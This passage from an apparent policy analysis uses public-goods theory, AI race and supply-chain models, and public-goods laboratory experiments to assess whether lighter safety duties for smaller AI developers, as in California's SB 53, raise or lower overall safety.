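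The argument supports a lighter duty for Minor but gives less support to a full exemption. Lawmakers could also reach 80 by requiring all of it from Major, but that would cut Major's payoff to 1600, less than half of its payoff without a law. The state laws are closer to this arrangement than to duties of 50 and 30, because they require a safety framework only from large developers.

In this model, exempting Minor keeps Major's voluntary contribution higher. If the law made Minor give 30 and left Major free to choose, Major would cut its contribution from 40 to 35, because Minor would have taken over some of the work. On the opposing view described earlier, Major cuts its own work to the legal minimum when it sees that Minor is exempt. Major would cut back out of resentment only if it cared about fairness or about Minor's advantage as a rival, and its payoff includes neither. Laboratory experiments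 can test whether people give less when others are forced to give more, as the model predicts.

### Why a member might wait for the others

Duties of 50 and 30 benefit both companies, but each would do better if only the other were bound. If Major must give 50 regardless, Minor gets 4225 by staying out and giving 15, compared with 4000 by joining. If Minor must give 30 regardless, Major also gets 4225 by staying out and giving 35. If both stay out for this reason, each gets 3600.

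Under a minimum participation clause, an agreement binds its members only once enough others have joined. If Minor refused to join, Major would therefore be free as well and would return to giving 40. Minor would then have 3600, instead of the 4225 it would have by refusing without the clause. Joining gives Minor 4000, so it joins. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Kyoto Protocol on climate both contain such clauses.

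The clause works only if Minor believes that Major will withdraw its extra effort. Minor should believe this, because Major gets 3250 if it keeps giving 50 alone and 3600 if both go back to their old contributions. A threat to stop all safety work would be much less convincing, because Minor would respond by giving 40, and Major would then want to give 30.

Olson cites an earlier version of this logic from the philosopher David Hume. Two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand people can't, because each looks for an excuse to leave the expense to the rest. A participation clause is meant to put every member in the position of the two neighbors, but the required number of participants is harder to set when there are more members. If twenty developers negotiate a pause and the clause requires fifteen,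 a developer that sees fifteen others sign can stay out and still benefit. If the clause requires all twenty, any one of them can block the pause or demand concessions for its signature.

A legislature doesn't need such a clause for the companies it regulates, because it can impose both duties. The clause matters when countries choose whether to join, or when developers do, as in the coordinated pauses that Alaga and Schuett proposed. In the example, Major faces the pressure not to slow down alone when it must give 50 while Minor has no duty to give.

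### When contributions do not simply add up

So far we have assumed that a unit of safety work from Minor is worth as much as a unit from Major, and that the total is their sum. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many shared goods work differently. The smallest contribution sets the level everyone gets of a weakest-link good, while the largest sets it for a best-shot good. Varian illustrates the three rules with a city's defenses. The strength of a single wall may depend on the builders' combined effort or on the height of its lowest point, and if there are several walls, only the highest may matter.

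Under the best-shot rule, with budgets of 100 for Major and 80 for Minor, there are two equilibria. In the first, Major gives 50 and Minor gives nothing, so Major's payoff is 2500 and Minor's is 4000. In the second, Minor gives 40 and Major gives nothing. Each company prefers the equilibrium in which the other contributes. A duty of 50 on Major alone ensures the first equilibrium, which provides more of the good. It displaces no useful contribution, because a smaller contribution from Minor would add nothing. Equal duties of 40 would be wasteful, because Major would still choose to give 50 and Minor's 40 would only reduce its own payoff from 4000 to 2000.

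In the weakest-link case, a duty on Major alone achieves nothing. Suppose Minor's budget is only 30. It is willing to give as much as 15, which maximizes its payoff at 15 × 15 = 225. Major gains nothing by giving more than Minor, so it also gives 15 and has a payoff of 85 × 15 = 1275. If the law makes Major give 50, the level stays at 15 and only Major's payoff changes, falling to 50 × 15 = 750.

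The weakest-link rule reduces the temptation to free-ride, since a member that cuts its contribution lowers the level for itself too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free-riding under this rule and the most under best-shot, and their experimental results matched. But the members still have to coordinate. If each company expects the other to give 5, both will give 5, and the same holds for any equal contributions between 0 and 15. A common standard of 15 would help both companies because each would know what to expect from the other.

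Major and Minor would disagree about a standard above 15. If both had to give 20, Major's payoff would rise from 1275 to 1600, while Minor's would fall from 225 to 200. Major would gain 325 and Minor would lose 25, so Major could compensate Minor and still be better off.

### Paying for the weakest member

Even without a law, Major may want to help Minor, because doing so raises the level of safety that Major itself enjoys. If Major gives Minor 5 units of cash, Minor's budget rises to 35 and it contributes 17.5 to safety. Major matches that contribution and keeps 77.5, so its payoff rises from 1275 to about 1356, while Minor's rises from 225 to about 306. Major does best by giving about 13.3, which brings the safety level to about 21.7 and the payoffs to about 1408 for Major and 469 for Minor.

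Vicary and Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*, compared two ways of helping a weaker member: giving it money, or paying directly for its part of the shared good. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, described a two-stage version of Vicary and Sandler's model, in which members first choose their gifts and then their contributions. With payoffs like those in the example, a cash gift leaves the donor better off only if the recipient has less than a third of their joint budget. Minor has 23% here, so Major helps. If Minor's budget were 80, its share would be 44%, and Major would keep its money.

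Cash and direct help have the same effect in the example. If Major spends 13.3 on Minor's security, Minor can cut its own security spending by part of that amount, just as it could divert part of a cash gift. Once Minor's budget falls below about 22.5, direct help becomes better for Major. Major then pays for both its own contribution and all of Minor's, at a level of 25, and Minor keeps its entire budget. According to Lei and colleagues' summary, Vicary and Sandler also found that cash can leave both sides better off than direct help when the two are equally efficient producers, so the ranking depends on preferences and costs.

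Lei and colleagues compared direct help with cash in an experiment with students in New Zealand, using budgets for which the theory predicts no difference. Direct help produced more of the shared good when the budgets were very unequal, and cash produced more when they were closer. A large developer and a small start-up resemble the very unequal case. A rival also can't easily divert direct help, such as security tools or staff on loan, to training a stronger model, which is an advantage the theory leaves out.

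Under the neutrality result, moving money from Major to Minor leaves the total unchanged when contributions add up and both companies contribute. When the weakest contribution determines the level of safety, the same transfer can raise safety for both. Reducing Minor's costs has a similar effect. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) shows that lowering even one member's likely costs benefits everyone, in a model where members don't know one another's actual costs. Simple templates and free testing tools would lower small developers' costs in this way.

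### Which safety work follows which rule

Safety research is the clearest best-shot case. If Major finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model and publishes it, Minor can use the method, and a weaker method of Minor's own adds little. Tests for dangerous capabilities are similar once one developer has built good ones. Exempting Minor from research duties would therefore reduce safety little, provided that someone does the research and publishes it. Varian shows that effort should come from whoever can supply it at the lowest cost. That may be a small laboratory with the right idea rather than the richest developer.

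The benefits of incident reports mostly add up. Each report gives regulators and developers another case to learn from, and one from Minor may be worth as much as one from Major. California and New York require both companies to report, which is consistent with this additive model. The model fits less well when several companies' models share the same weakness, because the first report of it is worth more than the rest.

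Protection against deliberate misuse comes closest to the weakest-link case. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can try several equally capable models and use the one with the fewest safeguards. A thief who wants the weights of a powerful model will prefer the company with the weakest security. Extra protection at Major achieves little if Minor's model is just as useful and easier to misuse or steal. If Minor's model were two years behind Major's, its weaker safeguards would matter much less.

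The companies' efforts to prevent internal accidents combine more like a sum, because better monitoring at Major makes a loss of control there less likely whatever Minor does. Joint restraint falls between a sum and a weakest-link rule. In Gan's model of a race, a company that slows down alone gets part of the benefit of a common slowdown, whereas under a strict weakest-link rule it would get none.

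The best penalty also differs between these cases. In Varian's model of efforts that add up, the best fine falls on the party that can prevent failure at the lowest cost. Under the weakest-link rule, making a party pay for every failure doesn't generally produce the right level of effort, but a standard of due care can. A party that meets the standard owes nothing after a failure, and one that falls short pays for the other party's losses. For theft and misuse, the company most likely to set the level of protection faces neither a detailed standard nor a civil penalty under SB 53.

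The effect of exempting small developers also depends on how many developers there are. Varian finds that when parties have equal stakes but different costs, adding more of them makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on their total effort, and less reliable if it depends on the weakest party's effort. As training gets cheaper and more companies cross 10^26 FLOP, exempting the small ones would do more harm to security against theft, even if it remained harmless for research.

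### How far firms fit the models

The budgets in the example are fixed, but a real developer can raise money, borrow or be sold. If a duty required Minor to have a safety team, its investors might pay for one, so the money would not come entirely out of Minor's other spending. They might also invest elsewhere instead. The companies in the example also value safety only for its benefit to the two of them. The joint optimum of 90 leaves out everyone else a disaster would harm, so the best total for the public is higher and the case for some duty is stronger.

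Full neutrality requires contributors to care only about the total, not about who provided it. Bernheim (1986) showed that this assumption leads to untenable conclusions. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, found that under the same assumption the share of people who give falls toward zero as the economy grows, which does not happen with charity. He concluded that a realistic model needs other motives for giving. Developers have such motives, since a published risk assessment can attract customers and recruits. Minor loses those advantages if it stops publishing because Major has started. Crowding out should therefore be weaker than the example predicts for work that carries a company's name, and closer to that prediction for anonymous work. California's incident reports are closer to anonymous work, because the state publishes them only in anonymized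 summaries.

The example also assumes that each company knows the other's budget. Barbieri and Malueg extend the 1986 model to private information and find that crowding out can be less than, equal to or greater than one-for-one. Few outsiders know what a private AI developer spends on safety, so the fall of 5 units for every extra 10 is an illustration, not an estimate.

Large contributors can change prices too. According to *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, neutrality no longer holds once contributors take into account how their decisions affect the relative prices of private goods. AI developers may be large enough for this to matter. If a legal duty made Major hire many more safety specialists, the specialists' wages might rise, and Minor might hire fewer of them even if it wanted as much safety as before.

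The most serious misfit is that the model leaves out competition. Olson distinguished firms in a market from groups that share a good that doesn't run out. A lobbying group welcomes new members who help to pay, whereas a firm wants its rivals to leave the industry. In the example, when Minor gives 15 instead of 30, Major is worse off only because there is less safety to share. A real developer in Minor's position could also spend the 15 units it saved on chips, train a better model and take Major's customers.

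## Models of AI developers that compete or build on one another

Two kinds of models include the competition and other business relations that models of shared goods leave out. In race models, developers or states compete for one prize and move faster when they take fewer precautions. In supply-chain models, one developer builds a general-purpose AI model, another adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. These models were not designed to study revenue thresholds, so the effect of a duty on one developer alone mostly has to be worked out from their assumptions.

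### A race for a single prize

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster, and every team gets a payoff of 0.

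A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster. If a rival wins without a disaster, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" toward that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose Major now has a better model than Minor, with a lead of 0.2, and the enmity is 0.5. To overtake, Minor must be 0.2 less safe than Major. If Major chose a safety level of 0.6, Minor could win with a level just under 0.4, which would be worth more to it than the 0.3 it would expect if it let Major win. If Major chose 0.4, Minor would have to go down to 0.2, and winning would then be worth no more to it than losing. Major therefore chooses 0.4, and the chance of a disaster is 60%.

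The paper does not cover legal duties, but its formulas can be used to calculate the effect of a minimum safety level. The calculations below use the same invented values for lead and enmity.

| Minimum safety level | Winner | Winner's safety | Major's payoff | Minor's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Major | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 for Major only | Minor | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 for Major only | Minor | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
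| 0.5 for both | Major | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

Requiring a minimum precaution level of 0.5 from Major alone makes the race more dangerous, because Major can no longer cut its precautions far enough to hold off Minor, which overtakes it with precautions at 0.3. Any minimum between 0.4 and 0.6 has the same effect. Above 0.6, Major still loses, but safety improves because Minor can win without cutting its own precautions so far.

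When both companies must reach a safety level of 0.5, Minor cannot undercut Major by enough to win. Major can then raise its safety to almost 0.7 and stay ahead, and both companies are better off than with no duties. A minimum of 0.5 for Minor alone would have the same result. In this race, then, a duty on the laggard makes the leader safer, whereas the state laws put their heavier duties on companies with more revenue.

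The harm from a duty on Major alone depends on the size of its lead. If the lead were 0.5 or more, Major would already take every precaution, and a duty would change nothing. If the two were level, as in the earlier examples, neither would take any precautions without a duty, because each could always win by being slightly less careful than the other. A minimum of 0.5 for Major alone would then raise the winner's safety to almost 0.5, but Minor would win every time by being slightly less safe than Major.

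Much of what the state laws require of large developers is disclosure, and Armstrong and colleagues found that information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance rises to 67% when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. A published risk assessment that reveals how far ahead Major is could therefore make the race more dangerous, even if its findings help other developers. A description of Major's testing procedures would reveal much less about its lead.

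### Laggards that gamble

In the race above, the laggard can always overtake the leader if it is reckless enough. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) examines when a laggard would want to try. In its model, two states compete for a military or political advantage. In each period, a state can deploy its most powerful version of a technology, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Both states learn over time, so the laggard may catch up.

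Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise the winner loses nothing and the loser loses an amount equal to the enmity, which is less than 1. So disaster is always worse than defeat, but a state may still risk disaster to avoid defeat.

A laggard that is far behind waits, because its technology would probably fail even if it cut corners. A capable laggard that strongly dislikes losing deploys the best version it has before it understands the risks. Whether an unequal race is more dangerous than a level one depends on this enmity multiplied by a measure of how well the laggard's less advanced technology performs. Under the paper's assumptions about the other risks, the unequal race is more dangerous when the result exceeds a certain value. In that case, the laggard becomes more careful if it catches up, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

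This suggests that requiring only the leader to wait would have mixed effects. It would remove the risk from the leader's early deployment, including deployment meant to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. It would also give the laggard more time. A weak or only moderately hostile laggard would use that time to learn, while a capable and hostile one would get more chances to gamble.

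In the same model, safety research does not always benefit everyone. In one of the paper's examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. When the chance is above about 20%, there is an outcome in which neither deploys anything while one is behind. A published method that reduced the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, by encouraging deployments that would not otherwise have happened. A large enough improvement would make the race safer.

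Two companies competing for customers are presumably less hostile than two states that are military rivals, and a court can stop a company from releasing a model. But a start-up that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second may behave more like the desperate laggard, and Minor has an equally capable model to take risks with.

In a simpler race model, described in *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), development teams choose in each round between SAFE, which follows safety precautions, and UNSAFE, which ignores them and is faster. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) studied races whose participants are not all alike, which is the relevant case for unequal duties.

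A small example shows when a difference in position would matter. Suppose Major has 9 steps left, Minor has 12, and the law requires only Major to play SAFE, which advances it one step a round. If UNSAFE is 1.5 times as fast, Minor finishes in 8 rounds and wins. If it is only 1.25 times as fast, Minor needs 9.6 rounds and loses. Under this duty, Minor can win only if UNSAFE is more than a third faster than SAFE. A safety framework that delays a release by a week is unlikely to make that much difference, but a long pause could.

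Some behavioral evidence suggests that falling behind encourages recklessness. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. If companies behaved this way, a duty on Major might make Minor more careful, both because Major would set a safer example and because Minor would be less far behind.

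### When each side would accept a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant domain. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. A state that pauses avoids this risk and may still win later. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage. Loss of control harms both states equally, and this harm can exceed the value of winning.

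Each state has two thresholds for this cost. Above one, it prefers to pause if its rival also pauses. Above the other, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. The frontrunner has lower thresholds than the laggard because it will probably win a slow contest anyway.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-take-all race, using the lower setting for technological uncertainty. The leads and costs are illustrative, and the results are calculated from them rather than taken from the paper.

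| Cost of losing control, relative to a safe win | If the states are level | If one leads by 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |

With a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner will pause even if the laggard races, once losing control is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard will join the pause only once that ratio reaches about 3.6, because its chance of winning is 12% if both pause but 38% if it alone races. If the loser kept 30% of the value of a safe win, the laggard would have less to gain from racing and would join at about 2.2.

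Now suppose that the harm from losing control is 1 and a law makes only the frontrunner pause. The laggard still races, but the total chance of disaster falls from 15% to about 6%, because the laggard wins only 38% of the time. In the race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a weak duty on the leader could increase the danger. The results differ because Roussel and colleagues fix the risk of racing at 15%, while Armstrong and colleagues let the laggard cut its precautions as far as it needs to. A duty on the leader alone is therefore safer if a laggard that is already racing has few precautions left to drop.

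When two rivals are evenly matched, requiring one to pause can be enough to make both pause. If the harm from losing control is 2, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause, but will race if it expects the other to race. If one state is required to pause, the other will expect it to do so and will pause voluntarily. If Major and Minor were in this position, a law that bound only Major could make Minor more restrained. If the harm were 1, Minor would race even if Major paused.

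These results warrant considerable caution. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. The model lets each of two states make only one decision and assumes that they agree on how bad a loss of control would be. Companies may give that outcome less weight than states do, because shareholders can lose no more than their investment, however large the public's losses. Companies may therefore be unwilling to pause voluntarily even if states would accept a moratorium.

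Unequal duties can also be part of an exchange. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyzes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Under the state laws, by contrast, Minor has lighter duties and doesn't have to give anything in return.

### A developer and the specialist who adapts its model

Companies in a supply chain want each other's products to succeed. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a model with two such companies. A general-purpose developer first brings an AI system to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts the system for a particular use and can make it safer. A regulator may set a minimum safety level (a "floor") for either company or both. In the simplest version, the two companies split revenue that depends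 only on the product's final safety.

Let β₀ be the safety level that the general-purpose developer reaches and β₁ the final level. The developer's share of revenue is δ, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the two companies' costs. The payoffs are:

- General-purpose developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and that the companies split revenue equally. Each gets half of the revenue from any safety it adds and pays the full cost, which grows with the square of its contribution. Each therefore adds 0.25, and the final safety level is 0.50. The table compares this case with cases that have various floors under the same equal split.

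| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Developer reaches | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | Paper |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 | Arithmetic |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 | Arithmetic |
| 0.30 | None | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.2125 | Arithmetic |
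| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 | Arithmetic |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Paper |

Without a safety floor, the two companies would have reached 0.50. A floor of 0.40 on the specialist lowers safety to 0.40, because the general-purpose developer knows that the specialist must now reach that level without help, and so stops investing. The general-purpose developer then gets half of 0.40, or 0.20, without spending anything, which is better than the 0.1875 it had before. The specialist makes the entire investment and earns almost nothing.

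The same happens with any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.50, and final safety falls to the level of that floor. Below 0.375, the developer would earn less than 0.1875 by stopping, so it keeps investing. Above 0.50, the developer must contribute something or the specialist will withdraw. A strict floor on the specialist can therefore make the product much safer, but it leaves the specialist with no profit.

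The cutoff of 0.375 is calculated from the paper's formulas, assuming a fixed equal split of revenue. In the paper's own example, the two companies renegotiate the split after the regulator announces a floor of 0.49 on the specialist. The general-purpose developer gets about 88% of the revenue and still invests, but safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some floor on the specialist lowers safety for every split in which both companies get a share. They also found the effect in simulations where the companies chose performance as well as safety, when the floors were just below the unregulated safety level and fell disproportionately on the specialist.

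A floor on the general-purpose developer alone avoids this problem. If the developer must reach 0.30, the specialist still adds 0.25, and the final level is 0.55. The specialist has no reason to add less. The developer moves first, so the specialist cannot make it do more by adding less. Each further unit of safety also brings in the same revenue, and the specialist's costs depend only on what it adds. In the shared-goods example, by contrast, extra safety from Major crowded out Minor's because the two were substitutes.

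Floors of 0.50 and 1.00 leave both companies better off because each must add 0.50. Without a law, they could promise each other to add that much, but the specialist would gain by breaking its promise. Once the developer had reached 0.50, the specialist would add only 0.25, raising its own payoff from 0.25 to 0.3125 and cutting the developer's to 0.125. The developer would expect this and invest less from the start. The law makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

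### Why suppliers are a poor guide to rivals

Major and Minor do not fit these two roles, because each has trained its own model and neither receives a share of the other's revenue. The specialist earns more when the general-purpose developer improves safety, whereas Minor may lose customers if Major's model becomes safer. Major and Minor also have no joint product, so Minor's exemption cannot free Major from work on one.

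The order of moves also matters. The general-purpose developer stops investing because it moves first and the specialist is legally required to do whatever remains. Major has no such assurance about Minor, which has few duties and does not work on Major's model. The closest parallel is the earlier case in which Major committed to a low contribution and left more to Minor, but there Minor acted out of self-interest rather than legal duty.

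A company's place in the supply chain also does not determine its size. A start-up can build a general-purpose model that a large bank then adapts. If the bank only fine-tuned the model lightly, it would probably have no duties under SB 53, regardless of its revenue. If the start-up were Minor, neither company would have to write a safety framework, even though together they had plenty of money and a frontier model.

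When Major supplies the AI model, California's law looks more like a minimum safety standard for the general-purpose developer alone, which raises safety in the theoretical model by Laufer and colleagues. Their warning applies more directly to rules for particular uses, such as a weak safety standard for medical chatbots that binds only the companies adapting someone else's AI model.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies a threshold that applies only to the general-purpose developer. The developer pays a regulatory cost unless its model is open enough to qualify as open source. One possible best response is to make the model exactly open enough to avoid the cost. A revenue threshold creates a similar incentive to stay just below it, though doing so requires a developer to give up sales.

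### Where the two families agree

Under both Armstrong and colleagues' and Laufer and colleagues' assumptions, a weak safety duty on one company can do more harm than a strong one. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, slightly raising the leader's minimum safety level lets the laggard win with fewer precautions. In Laufer and colleagues' supply chain model, a low minimum for the specialist lets the general-purpose developer stop investing in safety. In both cases the harm comes from how the company not bound by the duty responds, so a regulator who checked only whether the regulated company complied would miss it.

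Duties on both parties work better in each case and can leave both better off, but the duties need not be equal. In the race example, Major leads by 0.2, so Minor cannot overtake as long as its minimum is less than 0.2 below Major's. If Major's minimum were 0.5, Minor's could be 0.35, but a complete exemption would let Minor win. The shared-goods example also favored a lighter duty over an exemption, but there the lighter duty was a way to win Minor's consent.

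The models differ on how a rival responds when one company becomes more careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a rival that is behind overtakes the careful company. In the moratorium model, a rival that is level with it may pause too. In Gan's race among AI companies, rivals also slow down, but by less. Each response follows from the model's assumed payoffs, so the models cannot show which is most common among real developers. They also treat safety as precautions a developer takes with its own product, so they are more useful for judging joint restraint than for predicting whether Minor will report incidents or publish its research.

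## Laboratory experiments with unequal players

In the models of shared goods, Minor gives less when a law makes Major give more, and neither company cares whether the split is fair. Economists have tested both ideas by randomly assigning heavy or light duties to volunteers, usually students playing for small sums.

### The standard game

In the standard public-goods experiment, each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a shared fund. The experimenter adds to the fund and divides it equally among the players, regardless of how much each put in. In the two-player version in *Asymmetric obligations* (Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch, 2011), each player received 100 tokens per round. The experimenters added 20% to the fund, so each token put in paid 0.6 tokens to each player.

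| First player gives | Second player gives | First player ends with | Second player ends with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| 100 | 0 | 60 | 160 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 140 |

A player who cares only about money gives nothing, because a token put into the fund returns only 0.6 tokens to the giver. Yet both players do better if both give everything than if both give nothing.

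Real players fall between these extremes. *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision* (Keser, Markstädter and Schmidt, 2014) cites surveys of such experiments, in which players typically give 40% to 60% of their money in the first round. Contributions then shrink, and in the last round about 70% of players give nothing. Many players are conditional cooperators, who give if the others give and cut back if they don't. If Major behaved like this, it might reduce its safety work if it saw Minor doing little. In the shared-goods example, by contrast, each company would do more when the other did less.

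### Unequal duties with a weak fine

Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch told players that they were obliged to give a minimum amount, but left them free to give more or less. In each round, they checked each player with a probability of 1 in 12. A checked player who had given too little paid a fine of 1.2 times the shortfall, and one who had given more than the minimum received a reward of 1.2 times the excess. A player obliged to give 80 tokens could save 32 by giving nothing and faced an expected fine of only 8, so disobeying left the player better off on average.

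The 156 students played 10 rounds in fixed pairs. In some pairs both players had to give 80 and in others both had to give 20. In the pairs that most resemble Major and Minor, one had to give 80 and the other 20.

| Own duty | Partner's duty | Average contribution in the first round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 80 | 75 |
| 80 | 20 | 74.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 46 |
| 20 | 20 | 53 |

Players with the heavy duty gave the same amount whether or not their partner had it too. This is evidence against the fear that Major will cut back because it resents Minor's lighter duty. The evidence about Minor is less clear. Players with the light duty gave 7 fewer tokens when their partner had the heavy one. This difference was not statistically significant, but 33 unequal pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect.

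Players who had to give only 20 gave about 50 on average, roughly what players give at the start of games without any duty. They did not treat the light duty as the most they should give, so requiring only a short release notice from Minor need not convince it that a notice is all it owes.

The heavy duty raised contributions much more at first than later. Pairs in which both players had to give 80 gave a combined 150 in the first round, compared with 106 when both had to give 20. Over all 10 rounds, the averages were 117 and 103, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. In a later version of the paper, Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch describe the effect of the duties as temporary.

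By the last round, about half of the players with a duty of 80 gave less than 20, compared with only about 30% of those with a duty of 20. Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch suggest that breaking a rule feels equally bad however large the violation, so a player who has already decided to break it has little reason to stop at a small violation. If so, Minor might do less under a heavy duty it was certain to break than under a light one. But the heavy duty didn't lower average contributions over the whole game, so the result only weakly supports giving small developers lighter duties.

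### A duty without a fine

In *Behavioural Effects of Obligations*, Galbiati and Vertova (2007) examined why a weakly enforced duty has any effect. They divided 108 students into groups of six for a single round, with 20 tokens per player. The stated minimum contribution was 0, 4 or 16 tokens, and the chance of a check and the rate of the fine matched those in the two-player experiment. Players also reported how much they expected the others to give, and how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others.

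The level of the minimum clearly affected contributions. Part of the effect came through expectations, since conditional cooperators give more when they think others will. But players' answers also varied with the minimum when the others' contributions were held fixed, which suggests that a duty changes what people are willing to do as well as what they expect others to do. The effect through expectations would be weak for incident reports in California, because Minor can't see how many Major has filed.

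*Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2008) found that in a repeated version, the minimum affected how fast contributions declined but could not sustain cooperation over time. Contributions recovered for a while when the experimenters raised the minimum without warning, but kept declining as before when they lowered it. A developer that passes $500 million in revenue might similarly increase its effort at first and then let it decline.

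All of these players faced at least a small fine, whereas SB 53 sets no civil penalty for Minor. The evidence on duties without any penalty is inconsistent. In *How laws affect behavior*, Galbiati and Vertova (2014) report that such duties have a "sizeable effect" on cooperation. Keser and colleagues describe that effect as moderate and limited to high duties. Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch, citing an earlier study by Galbiati and Vertova, say that duties without incentives are too weak to change behavior significantly.

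The studies disagree less about what a weak penalty adds. Galbiati and Vertova report that in the 2014 experiments, duties and weak incentives reinforced each other and together supported high contributions. According to Keser and colleagues, weak incentives without a duty had little effect. Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch also cite a study of Swiss cantons that abolished compulsory voting. Turnout fell significantly only in cantons that had charged non-voters a symbolic fine, so the duty seems to have mattered mainly where it carried some penalty, however small.

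Minor's duties under SB 53 carry no fines, but they are light, which makes Minor more likely to comply. In the two-player experiment, about 10% of players with the light duty fell short of it in the first round, compared with about 30% of those with the heavy duty. A release notice takes little work and its absence would be easy to notice, so Minor will probably publish one. An incident report can embarrass the company, and outsiders may not know if one is missing, so the lack of a fine is more likely to matter there. Even a small fine might improve reporting by more than its amount would suggest.

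Major resembles the player with a duty of 80 and a fine too small to make compliance the more profitable choice. The experiment suggests that Major's compliance could weaken after a few years. However, the players were anonymous, so they did not face the publicity that probably matters more to Major than the fine.

### Forced gifts and free ones

Players in those experiments could ignore the minimum. Andreoni (1993) made it compulsory in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, so he could measure how far forced gifts replace voluntary ones. He also changed the payoffs so that even a selfish player would give something, as in the example with two budgets. Each player had seven tokens. Self-interested players would each give three, while the group would do best if each gave six.

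Andreoni ran the experiment with 108 students in groups of three. Some students were not required to give anything, while others had to give at least two tokens. Andreoni described this requirement to them in several ways. In theory, players required to give two tokens would give only one more, leaving the total unchanged.

| | Forced | Free | Total per player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No forced gift | 0 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
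| Forced gift of two tokens | 2 | 1.35 | 3.35 |

The required gift of two tokens cut voluntary giving by half and raised total giving by only 0.57 tokens, or about a fifth. Crowding out was therefore 71.5% of the required amount. Players stayed in the same group for four rounds at a time, and crowding out rose to 84% in the last of the four, when they had no further dealings with the group to protect.

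Part of the increase came directly from the forced gift's two-token minimum. Without the forced gift, players gave zero or one token in about 16% of choices. Raising only those contributions to two would have increased the average by about 0.25, less than half of the actual increase. The generous players must therefore have become more generous. Players gave four or more tokens in 39% of choices with the forced gift, compared with 26% without it.

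In Andreoni's explanation, people who enjoy giving may still hold back if they fear that others will take advantage of them. Requiring everyone to give limits how far others can do so, because each player knows that the rest will give at least two tokens. A law that bound both Major and Minor would give each company this assurance, but a law that binds only Major assures only Minor, which does less of the safety work. If Andreoni is right, exempting Minor removes one of the reasons why crowding out was incomplete.

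In the two-player experiment, the heavily burdened players did not show this sensitivity to a partner's lighter duty. But their partners still had to give 20 tokens and gave more than twice that, so the heavily burdened players had little reason to feel exploited. A harder test would pair them with partners who had no duty and gave nothing.

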